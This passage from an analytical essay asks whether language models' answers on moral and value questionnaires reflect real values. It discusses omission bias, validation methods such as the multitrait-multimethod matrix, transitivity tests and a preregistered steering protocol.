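A defender of these questionnaires could reply that people don't always act on their values either. Someone may value health and still skip the gym. If we accept Schwartz's questionnaire as a measure of people's values despite a correlation of only .41, it seems unfair to reject it for models because of a correlation of .32.

Squaring the correlations in Huang and colleagues' results gives the share of variation explained, which is about 17% for people and 10% for models. Each correlation rests on only ten pairs of numbers, one for each value, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The study gives no good reason to think that models are less consistent than people.

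The reply works less well for Jung and colleagues' results. They instead measured whether models that score higher on a test also show more of the behaviour, and for sexism and racism the higher-scoring models showed less. People's inconsistency can explain a weak correlation but not a negative one. Jung and colleagues also cite studies in which people's scores on such tests correlate positively with their behaviour, but they didn't give people the same tasks as the models, so we can't directly compare the strength of the correlations.

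We have reasons besides their behaviour to think that people's answers reflect values. People can usually say why they skipped the gym, they often feel guilty about it, and we know from our own lives what it is like to value something and fail to act on it. With a model, behaviour is a much larger part of the evidence, so if a score is only weakly linked to behaviour, we have less reason to think it measures a value.

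### Moral performance and moral competence

Better behaviour wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model might give the right answers for the wrong reasons. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author Joshua May's university, performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations.

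Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie keeps a surprise party secret. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model would take the party into account and ignore the day. A model that had only learned which answers people approve of might do the same in familiar cases but go wrong in unfamiliar ones.

Haas and colleagues describe a facsimile problem. As Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) summarise it in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Most recoveries in this literature are evidence only of performance, because a facsimile of human morality would probably produce them too. Haas and colleagues therefore want new tests that use unfamiliar questions and vary both the relevant and the irrelevant details.

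Their concern matters in practice because a facsimile may break down when the question format changes. Haas and colleagues describe research in which models gave different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Nearly all the questionnaire results in this literature come from models choosing from a list.

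Libert and colleagues found that wording can have a large effect even in frontier models. They put nine of them into simulated jobs, such as monitoring an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing while the instructions say to wait for legal review. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant detail shifted how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points. The dilemmas were meant to have two defensible answers, so a small influence could tip the decision, and the study didn't test people on them. But if a model almost always intervenes under one wording and almost never under another, it is hard to say which response shows its values.

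## Would an accurate copy of human moral psychology be a correct representation of values?

A model that passes every test so far accurately copies human moral psychology in at least one respect. Calling its values correct also requires the fifth premise, that matching people is what makes values correct.

Whether an accurate copy would be correct depends on what "correct" means. A value representation is descriptively correct if it matches how people actually judge, reflectively correct if it matches what they would endorse after thinking carefully about the facts and arguments, and normatively correct if it matches what is right. Some philosophers think that what is right is simply what people would endorse after ideal reflection, so the last two may coincide. Descriptive correctness clearly differs from both, since a model that perfectly copied the moral opinions of a slave-owning society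 would be descriptively correct but have terrible values.

### Omission bias

People often judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Psychologists call this omission bias, and it can make people prefer to do nothing. Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 100,000 children, and a vaccine fully prevents the disease but kills 5 in every 100,000. Some parents will refuse the vaccine because they would blame themselves more for a death from the injection than for a death from the disease.

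A model that refuses the vaccine as often as real parents do is descriptively correct, and would be useful for planning a vaccination campaign. A model that always accepts the vaccine makes the choice that halves the child's risk of dying. It may also be closer to what parents would choose on reflection, if most of them would change their minds after comparing the two risks.

Omission bias looks like a mistake in the vaccine case, but it doesn't always. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth and transplanting the organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon should do nothing, and few people would call that a bias. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, generally see no deep difference between killing and letting die, so they have to explain this case some other way, perhaps by the damage to trust in hospitals. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they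 would produce better results, and many hold that killing is worse than letting someone die. For them, a model that treated acts and omissions exactly alike would leave out something important. They could still think refusing the vaccine is a mistake, because the vaccine lowers the risk to the child who receives it, whereas the surgeon would sacrifice one person for others.

People's judgments may also reflect more than the difference between acting and not acting. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication of omission bias, found that people saw those who acted as causing the harm more directly and intending it more than those who did not act, with effects of *d* = 0.21 to 0.58. These perceptions were associated with harsher moral judgments. Most moral theories treat intentions as relevant to blame, so part of the asymmetry would be reasonable if those who acted did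 intend the harm more, but it would rest on a misreading of the scenario if both people had the same intentions.

### Inaction and "no" in language models

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether models share this pattern. They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all of which are now old. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

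In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Respect for moral rules therefore doesn't explain the preference, and deontologists don't defend this pattern.

The models also seemed more altruistic than people, but only when altruism meant doing nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A researcher who used only one kind of question could have reported human-like or near-perfect altruism,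 depending on which kind they used.

In two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models had a second bias, a tendency to answer "no". Their advice could therefore reverse depending on whether a question asked about staying in a meeting or leaving it. For everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

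The models' omission bias is partly correct as a description of people, because it has the same direction as people's bias but a different size. Their bias towards "no" is incorrect in every sense. People hardly show it, nobody would endorse it on reflection, and no moral theory makes the right choice depend on how the question is worded.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases come from. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong forms of both biases, while Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in experiments, and the version without assistant training did not. This points to assistant training as the cause, although the comparison covers only one family of models. A model without such training might also look unbiased because its answers follow the questions less closely.

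If assistant training is the cause, "matching people" is an ambiguous goal. Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of the assistants' replies. A model can learn from those ratings which replies people like while its own judgments become less like people's judgments.

More recent models still favour inaction to some extent. For *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. If a model answers "no" both when asked whether to have the friend kill the deer and when asked whether to stop the friend, the deer is left to suffer in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this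 pair of answers as omission bias.

Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. Two of the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates of 18% and 12%. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary dilemmas, because the team kept only those on which a model's answers had differed depending on which moral philosopher it was playing. The eight models in the main comparison averaged 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample.

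These rates may also partly reflect a habit of saying "no", which means inaction in both versions. A third question, in which "yes" means inaction, would help to separate the two:

| Question | Always prefers inaction | Always answers "no" | Wants the deer to die quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will you have your friend kill the deer? | No | No | Yes |
| Will you stop your friend from killing it? | No | No | No |
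| Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes |

Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. Doing nothing in both versions isn't necessarily inconsistent, since someone could find both outcomes acceptable or think the decision belongs to the friend.

When the models were told to reason step by step, their average rate of omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, although the rate of answering "yes" to both questions rose from 6% to 14%. Zhu and Lazar count the study by Cheung and colleagues among the pessimistic studies of models' moral reasoning that they think overstate their case. They attribute the low scores on the test they revisited to poor elicitation. The drop in omission bias gives them some support, but even with step-by-step reasoning, the outcome the models favoured still depended on the default in 28% of the dilemmas.

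### Can psychology show that an intuition is mistaken?

Some philosophers have tried to settle disputes about intuitions by looking at where they come from. The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas such as whether to divert a trolley or whether to push a man in front of it. He proposed that emotional processes drive typically deontological judgments, such as the refusal to push, and that slower, more deliberate processes drive typically consequentialist ones.

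Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, uses this research to argue that we should not trust our strong emotional reactions to close-range violence. We developed these reactions because, for most of our evolutionary history, people could hurt each other only at close range. Singer sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only recently. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism over other theories.

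Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs their main argument roughly as follows:

1. Deontological intuitions come from an emotional process that responds to how close and personal a harm is.
2. How close and personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, and we should not rely on them.

Berker replies that the brain scans add nothing to the argument, which is just as strong without the word "emotional". It depends on the claim that closeness makes no moral difference. No scan can show this, and Singer and Greene themselves accept that it is a moral judgment. Berker also doubts that deontological intuitions respond to closeness, since Greene admits that his first attempt to define it failed. And a deontologist could use the same form of argument against consequentialist intuitions,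 by saying that they ignore something relevant, such as the fact that people are separate individuals.

Berker thinks the arguments that do rely on the science are bad. If we distrust intuitions because they evolved, we should distrust consequentialist intuitions too, and even mathematics. Calling an intuition a heuristic, or mental shortcut, doesn't show that it's unreliable either. Psychologists can show that people use unreliable shortcuts to estimate probabilities by comparing the estimates with known right answers, but people disagree about the right answers in ethics. Calling omission bias a "bias" likewise assumes an answer to a disputed moral question.

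In a later version of the argument, fast, automatic responses are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, so we should rely on them less for new moral problems. This version doesn't rely on the claim that closeness is irrelevant. But we would already need some idea of the right answers in familiar situations to know that these responses work well there.

Berker's objection is to neuroscience, and it would be wrong to apply it to every experiment. For example, court records might show that judges punish Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for the same crime. To call this unjust, we need the moral premise that race is irrelevant, but without the records we might not know it was happening. Berker allows brain scans a smaller role of this kind, as clues to what our intuitions respond to.

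Cheung and colleagues' experiments provide the same sort of information as the court records. They show that models' answers depend on whether a question calls for a "yes" or a "no". Everyone agrees that this is morally irrelevant, so we can call it a fault. The answers also depend on whether an option involves acting, but philosophers disagree about whether that is relevant, and the experiments can't settle it. Knowing that this tendency came from assistant training doesn't help either, just as knowing that an intuition evolved doesn't tell us whether it is mistaken.

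### Considered judgments as a starting point

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium gives human judgments a more positive role. We begin with our considered judgments, those made calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. We then look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, we revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until the principles and judgments fit together.

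Singer rejects this way of testing moral theories. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism*, also from 2005, he argues that the role of heuristics in moral judgment undermines the common objection that utilitarianism conflicts with our intuitions. *Fresh Air?* defends Rawls's method against this kind of attack. If Greene's findings discredit only some intuitions, we can take that into account when we decide which judgments to revise. If they discredit all of them, rational argument in ethics may be impossible on any method, not just reflective equilibrium.

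Reflective equilibrium probably gives the best philosophical reason to care whether a model matches people, but it doesn't make people's questionnaire answers the standard of correctness. Most of the human data in this literature are quick ratings from participants who never see where their answers conflict or get a chance to revise them. A model that matched those ratings perfectly would have the same conflicts.

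The two questions about the deer show how reflection could change the target. Someone who first answers "no" to both may compare them, decide that the deer's suffering matters most, and ask the friend to kill it. Another person with the same first answers may conclude that she shouldn't order a killing but needn't prevent one, and keep both answers. A model that copied their first answers would be reflectively correct only for the second person.

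### Whose values does an average represent?

If people still disagree after reflection, an average of their judgments may represent nobody. Suppose half of a population rates an act 1 out of 7 and the other half rates it 7. A model that answers 4 matches the average but is three points away from everyone. Its mean squared error is 9, the lowest possible, while a model that answers 1 or 7 matches half the population exactly and has an error of 18. If the sample is unrepresentative, the average also depends on who happened to take part.

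A model could give the majority's answer instead, but that would hide the minority's. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, found that the answers of GPT-4 and other models of the time broadly matched people's preferences about whom a self-driving car should save, such as saving more lives over fewer, but were more uncompromising.

Majorities can also contradict themselves. Suppose three people are discussing whether a colleague acted wrongly, and they agree that she did so only if she broke a promise and it was wrong to break it:

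| Person | Did she break a promise? | Was it wrong to break such a promise? | Did she act wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each person's own answers are consistent. A model that matched the majority on every question would get a perfect score with a set of answers that none of the three people gave.

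Researchers can avoid some of these problems by scoring a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025), the test that Zhu and Lazar revisited, does this for 1,000 dilemmas, using the philosophers' lists of considerations. To check that the lists didn't favour one side, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. A model can therefore score well on either side of a reasonable dispute.

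The lists still represent the opinions of 53 particular experts, over half of them American. They also contain mistakes. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of them broke the test's own rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

### Predicting people, advising them and acting for them

Researchers therefore need to choose a target that suits the model's purpose. A model meant to predict people should copy their mistakes. A health department that wants to predict how many parents will refuse a vaccine needs a model whose omission bias is as strong as people's, and which estimates the share of parents who will refuse instead of giving one typical answer. The chatbots that Cheung and colleagues tested would probably predict too many refusals, if their stronger-than-human preference for inaction extends to vaccines.

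A model that advises a parent should aim for what that parent would endorse on reflection. A good adviser would compare the two risks and give the same advice however the parent worded the question. It could also explain that some people think causing a death is worse than allowing one, and let the parent decide how much that matters. An adviser that copied human omission bias might reinforce a hesitation that the parent would abandon after comparing the risks. A good adviser would still need to know about the bias to understand why the parent was hesitating.

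A system that acts for people raises the normative question directly. Suppose a clinic uses one to book children's vaccinations. Someone has to decide whether the system books an appointment unless the parents object, or only if they ask. If fewer children get vaccinated because the system waits for parents to ask, some will die. Parents' average opinion is relevant evidence, especially if it would survive reflection, but it can't settle the question because parents disagree and the majority may be wrong. The clinic needs a moral argument for its choice of default. Since reasonable people will dispute that argument, the clinic also needs a fair way to make the decision and an easy way for parents to opt out.

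## What would a stronger test look like?

A system that predicts parents' choices about vaccines needs a different target from one that makes those choices for them. Whatever the target, the test should be severe in Mayo's sense, meaning that a model without the claimed value representation would probably fail it. Researchers can make a test more severe by measuring each value in more than one way and adding tests that each rule out a particular rival explanation.

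### Measuring each value in two ways

Campbell and Fiske introduced the classic method in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They pointed out that every test score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods and look at all the correlations together.

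Suppose a researcher measures benevolence and power in 200 models, once with a questionnaire and once by recording what the models choose in realistic tasks. Each score is roughly

score = *t* × value + *m* × habit + noise

The "habit" is a tendency tied to the method, such as giving the most socially acceptable answer on a questionnaire. It raises benevolence scores and lowers power scores. In this example, the two values correlate at −.4 and the habits in the two methods are unrelated. The table compares a case where the scores mostly reflect the values (*t* = .8, *m* = .2) with one where they mostly reflect the habits (*t* = .35, *m* = .8).

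| Correlation between | Mostly values | Mostly habits |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence by questionnaire and benevolence by tasks | .64 | .12 |
| Power by questionnaire and power by tasks | .64 | .12 |
| Benevolence and power, both by questionnaire | −.30 | −.69 |
| Benevolence and power, both by tasks | −.30 | −.69 |
| Benevolence by one method and power by the other | −.26 | −.05 |

Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria. Two measures of the same value should correlate well above zero. That correlation should be stronger than any between different values measured by different methods, and stronger than any between different values measured by the same method. The values should also relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses, though testing this requires at least three values. The scores that mostly reflect values pass. The others fail because .12 is far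 weaker than −.69 and, with 200 models, isn't significantly different from zero.

A researcher who used only the questionnaire would be more impressed by the wrong scores, the ones driven by habits. They show an opposition between benevolence and power that is more than twice as strong, so they seem to recover Schwartz's theory better. They would also be more reliable. If only the noise changed between two rounds of testing, the rounds would correlate at .76 for the habit-driven scores and .68 for the others.

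Campbell and Fiske found real cases like this. In one study, interviewers measured 57 people's attitudes to their fathers and their bosses, and the two correlated at .64. A checklist of traits also provided a measure of the same people's attitudes, and for attitude to the boss, the interview and checklist measures correlated at −.10. Without the second result, the first would look like good evidence for a general attitude to authority.

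Very stable scores can be just as misleading when a language model does the measuring. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a model rate 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation for how much concern about AI they expressed. Agreement across five runs was above .99, but the ratings correlated at only .03 to .18 with the concerns that the same stakeholders had reported in a survey. The model may still have read the submissions correctly, since organisations can say one thing in public and another in a survey. But the agreement between runs couldn't show whether the ratings measured the stakeholders' public statements or the concerns they reported in the survey.

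### Shared habits, model size and noise

The two methods need to be as different as possible. If both the questionnaire and the tasks offer a list of options, a habit of choosing the most acceptable one could affect both. In the habit-driven case above, if the two habits correlate at .7, the two measures of benevolence correlate at .57, which looks like reasonable convergence. But benevolence measured by one method also correlates at −.50 with power measured by the other, so a general tendency to look nice could explain nearly everything. Adding a third value that is also socially acceptable but isn't closely tied to either, such as self-direction, would help.

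Differences in model size can also create a misleading correlation between two measures. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract from models' benchmark scores often just reflect model size. If size correlated at .8 with both measures of benevolence, it could produce the whole .64 correlation between them. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing altered versions of one model.

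Noise causes the opposite problem, because it weakens correlations and can make a good measure fail. Dividing the .64 in the table by the reliability of .68 gives .94, a better estimate of how closely the two measures would agree without noise. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a fuller version of this correction, which uses several items for each combination of trait and method and tests each criterion statistically. This only works if the items group together as the theory predicts, and they did not in the questionnaires that Peereboom and Sühr gave to language models.

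*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three criteria to language models playing users with assigned personalities, in 360 tests covering six traits. Measures of the same trait correlated significantly in 99% of the tests, with an average correlation of .73, but only 68% of the tests met all three criteria. A researcher who checked only for convergence would have accepted nearly every measure.

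Someone also has to score the behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of 2,500 replies as its main standard, because language models may share the biases of the models they judge.

### Experiments that nobody has run yet

A model can't recall the result of an experiment that took place after its training ended. Researchers can write new scenarios and publish the model's predictions before running the experiment on people. Hewitt and colleagues came close to this with their unpublished experiments. Registering the predictions in advance also prevents researchers from rewriting the prompt until the answers fit or quietly dropping the failures.

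Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends registering the prompts, the exact model version and the analysis, and disclosing every prompt the researchers tried and abandoned. The version matters because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and the updated model may have been trained on the results.

The predictions should be precise. "People will object more when the harm is deliberate" is easy to get right from a general idea of how such studies turn out, while "acceptance will fall by 10 to 15 percentage points" is much harder. The set should also include some effects the researchers expect not to find, for the same reason that failed findings make good controls. Even perfect predictions would mainly support the descriptive claim.

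### Varying features independently

The two standard trolley cases, pushing a man and diverting the trolley, differ in several ways, including physical contact and whether the death is a means of saving the others. If those features always occur together, no analysis can show which one a model responds to.

Researchers can solve this by generating scenarios from templates and varying each feature separately. The harm could be a means or a side effect, the person could cause it or allow it, and it could be avoidable or bound to happen anyway. Two versions of each feature give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of every template, so 30 templates give 240 scenarios. The effect of any one feature is then a simple difference:

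effect of "means" = average rating when the harm is a means − average rating when it is a side effect

Every other feature appears equally often on both sides, so its influence cancels out. The same scenarios also show whether one feature matters more when another is present. These interactions are a harder test, since GPT-4 reproduced far fewer interactions than main effects in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

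A language model that writes the scenarios may use harsher words whenever the harm is a means, so the wording would vary along with the feature. Researchers need to check for this weakness in the method.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) shows why it helps to vary features separately. In its experiment, 590 people compared moral analyses by six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with analyses by people who weren't philosophers. On 12 published vignettes, no model did worse than people on any of five aspects of moral reasoning, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each vignette. On 12 new scenarios, which mixed the important facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. But the new scenarios were both less familiar and more detailed, so either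 difference could be the cause. Testing old and new scenarios, each with and without irrelevant details, would separate the two effects.

### Beating a simple baseline

Recovering a known finding is more convincing if a crude method can't do the same. For questionnaires, the obvious comparison is a program that uses only how similar the items are in meaning.

Suppose a model's answers imply a pattern of correlations between items, and this pattern correlates with the human one at .75. A prediction based on word similarity alone correlates with the human pattern at .70. The model seems to explain 56% of the variation in the human pattern (.75²). But word similarity alone explains 49%, and if the two predictions correlate with each other at .85, adding the model raises the total to 58%. Only the extra nine percentage points need an explanation other than wording, and even those could come from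 a better grasp of what the items mean.

The right baseline depends on the test. For moral ratings, researchers could use a program that only sorts acts into good and bad. For value questionnaires, they could use a rule that always picks the most socially acceptable answer.

### Can models rank moral wrongs?

Some tests don't need a human result as a target. If a model weighs moral values against each other, its choices should at least form a ranking. If it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. This is called transitivity. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for it in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

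They showed each model two one-sentence descriptions of wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong broke one of seven principles based on Moral Foundations Theory, with physical and emotional care counted separately and liberty included. They used six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and presented all 21 pairs of principles in both orders. This gave 12 groups of 21 choices per model, and 60 groups across all models. They directly read the probability the model gave each answer, so they didn't need to ask repeatedly.

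The loosest standard required a single ranking that agreed with the likelier choice in every pair, and 36 of the 60 groups met it. When the team required a probability of at least 90% for every choice, only eight did, six of them from GPT-5.2. A third standard allowed a model to switch between several rankings, as a person might who puts loyalty first on some days and fairness on others. Among other conditions, this requires that for any three acts

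*P*(A worse than B) + *P*(B worse than C) − *P*(A worse than C) ≤ 1

Thirteen groups met this standard.

The models' choices clearly have some structure, since they produced a consistent ranking of the seven principles in 36 of 60 cases, and coin flips would do so only about once in 400 attempts. But much of that structure depends on the order of the options. Swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other. Testing the reversed order is essential because a model that always chose the first option could pass perfectly if the pairs listed the principles in a fixed sequence.

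When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 groups, four of the five models had a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two principles first and last. Yet the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from their separate groups. An invented example shows how averaging can create order:

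| | *P*(A worse than B) | *P*(B worse than C) | *P*(A worse than C) | Likelier choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | .90 | .90 | .40 | A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than A |
| Group 2 | .40 | .40 | .90 | B worse than A, A worse than C, C worse than B |
| Average | .65 | .65 | .65 | A worst, then B, then C |

Both groups have circular preferences, but their average is a perfect ranking. Many recoveries in this literature rely on averages, so they could hide the same kind of inconsistency.

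In every set in the study, people had rated the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts, so the models may have ranked severity rather than principles. Order also affects people's moral judgments. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models would be more consistent if they reasoned before answering.

### Do irrelevant details change what a model notices?

Another test without a human target checks whether a model still identifies the same moral features when irrelevant material is added. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, list the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases. The cases covered all five moral foundations in four settings, from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The models then received the same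 cases with an unrelated emotional or neutral story, extra details or an earlier chat on another topic.

A separate program turned the features into vectors and measured how similar the lists were in meaning. Average similarity to the original lists ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated cases had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, so the models were evidently still responding to the specific case. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, which Kilov and colleagues interpret as a change in format more than in moral content.

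These results are more encouraging than the ones from 2025, and the models are newer. But beating the similarity between unrelated cases is a weak test, because a model could miss one decisive fact and still produce a list much like its original. Measuring how similar two lists are when a model is given the *same* case twice would show how much of the gap below 1 comes from the irrelevant material.

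Kilov and colleagues also tested a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and its scores sometimes fell as low as those for unrelated cases. The measure can therefore detect unstable lists, although a model this weak might give unstable lists even without distractions.

A model could also pass by giving the same bland list every time. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. A stronger test would also include changes that *should* matter, such as the rewording of "shame" to "shave", and check that the lists change.

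### Consistent but bad values

A model can be perfectly consistent and have terrible values. If we reversed every choice in a perfectly consistent moral ranking, the new ranking would be just as consistent. A model that always judged disloyalty worse than wounding a bystander would pass the transitivity test, and so would one that ranked wrongs by the length of the sentence describing them. A model that reliably noticed who was vulnerable in order to exploit them would pass the stability test.

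Inconsistency is evidence against the claim that a model has a settled ranking of values. It is weaker evidence that the model's values are bad, since it may be reasonable for a model that serves many people to draw on more than one moral outlook.

### How researchers validate their measures now

Most researchers check far less than this. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 tasks. Nearly all the tasks involved labelling text. The review mostly left out studies of the models themselves, so it doesn't directly describe research on models' values, but it shows what leading journals accept.

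For 39 of the 50 tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with an accepted measure of the same concept, usually human labels, which is convergent evidence. They rarely checked whether the model was measuring a related concept instead. For eight tasks they reported no validation, and for 28 of the other 42 they used only one kind. In 29 tasks the prompt named the concept in a word or short phrase, such as "offensive", without defining it.

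The accepted measures were sometimes doubtful too. In six of the eight tasks that used an off-the-shelf text-analysis tool as the standard, the researchers hadn't checked that the tool worked on their material. Desai and colleagues warn that a new measure checked only against earlier ones can reproduce their mistakes.

### Correcting a model with fresh human answers

For researchers who want to know about people, there is a way to use a model without trusting it. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which combines a model's predictions with a smaller set of new human answers. One version estimates an average as follows:

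estimate = people's average − λ × (model's average for the people surveyed − model's average for the wider group)

Suppose 500 randomly chosen people rate the importance of helping a neighbour at 4.0 on average. A model predicts an average of 4.6 for the same 500 people and 4.8 for 20,000 others from the same population. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.0 − (4.6 − 4.8) = 4.2. The model's ratings are 0.6 too high, but that error affects both of its averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference of 0.2 suggests that the 500 people rate helping slightly lower than the population as a whole does. In practice, researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ shrinks towards zero if the predictions are useless.

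Even highly accurate labels need the correction. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the 95% confidence intervals from an analysis of its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when the errors are related to what the researcher is studying, such as political affiliation.

So far the gains have been modest. One study added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones, and the resulting estimates were at best as precise as estimates from 11,275 real decisions. For a simple average, a gain of that size would mean the predictions correlated with individual decisions at only about .35.

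Calibration works even if the model represents no values, so an accurate calibrated estimate doesn't validate a value representation. Calibration also requires human answers to the question being studied, so it can't be used where none exist.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to show that an open model represents benevolence in a way that guides its choices. Lin advises naming a measure after the behaviour it records until the evidence justifies a human label, so the researcher first calls the measure "concern for the welfare of people affected by a task".

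The researcher computes concept vectors for benevolence, power and self-direction, using a labeller whose instructions don't mention Schwartz's theory. The researcher then gives the model 240 new tasks, made up of eight versions of each of 30 templates. In one template, the model has to book the cheapest flight for a family and finds that a long connection would leave the grandfather without his medicine. The versions vary how serious the harm is, how much it would cost to avoid, and an irrelevant detail such as the airline's name. The model replies in its own words, so it can't pick the nicest option from a list.

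The model does every task without steering, with each of the three vectors, with the benevolence direction removed from its activity, and with each of 99 control vectors, some random and some computed from shuffled labels. These 104 conditions produce 24,960 replies. The model also answers a new questionnaire in each condition. A language model from another company scores all the replies for concern, and people compare 1,000 pairs of replies without knowing how the researcher produced them. The researcher then uses these comparisons to calibrate the language model's scores.

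Before collecting any data, the researcher registers these predictions:

| Prediction | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Steering towards benevolence makes the replies show more concern | Five or more of the 99 control vectors have at least as strong an effect |
| The effect is specific to benevolence | Steering towards power or self-direction raises concern at least half as much |
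| The effect extends beyond the questionnaire | Questionnaire scores rise but the replies don't change |
| The model uses this direction without steering | Removing it leaves the replies just as concerned |
| Serious harm matters and the airline's name doesn't | The name changes the replies as much as the seriousness of the harm |
| People notice the difference | They pick the steered reply as more concerned less than 60% of the time |

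Failure on any of the first three predictions would refute the claim. Failure on the fourth alone would narrow it, because the model might represent benevolence well enough for steering to work without relying on that direction in normal use, or it might have a backup that takes over when the direction is missing. If the fifth failed, the replies would depend on something other than the person's welfare. If the sixth failed, the scoring model would probably be detecting a change in style that people don't recognise as concern.

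A stronger test would cost about $35,000, and the largest item would be three months of the researcher's time at $8,000 a month. The human ratings would be fairly cheap. With eight ratings per pair, as in the 2025 experiment by Kilov and Hendy, 1,000 pairs would need 8,000 ratings, or five from each of 1,600 people. If each person spends 15 minutes and earns $12 an hour, the ratings would cost $4,800, or $6,400 with a one-third platform fee. Computing and automatic scoring might add $1,000, and two experts who each spend 40 hours checking the tasks at $50 an hour would add $4,000.

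The steering and removal tests need only computing and automatic scoring, so the researcher should run them first. If the control vectors work as well as the benevolence vector, the researcher can stop the project before paying any raters.
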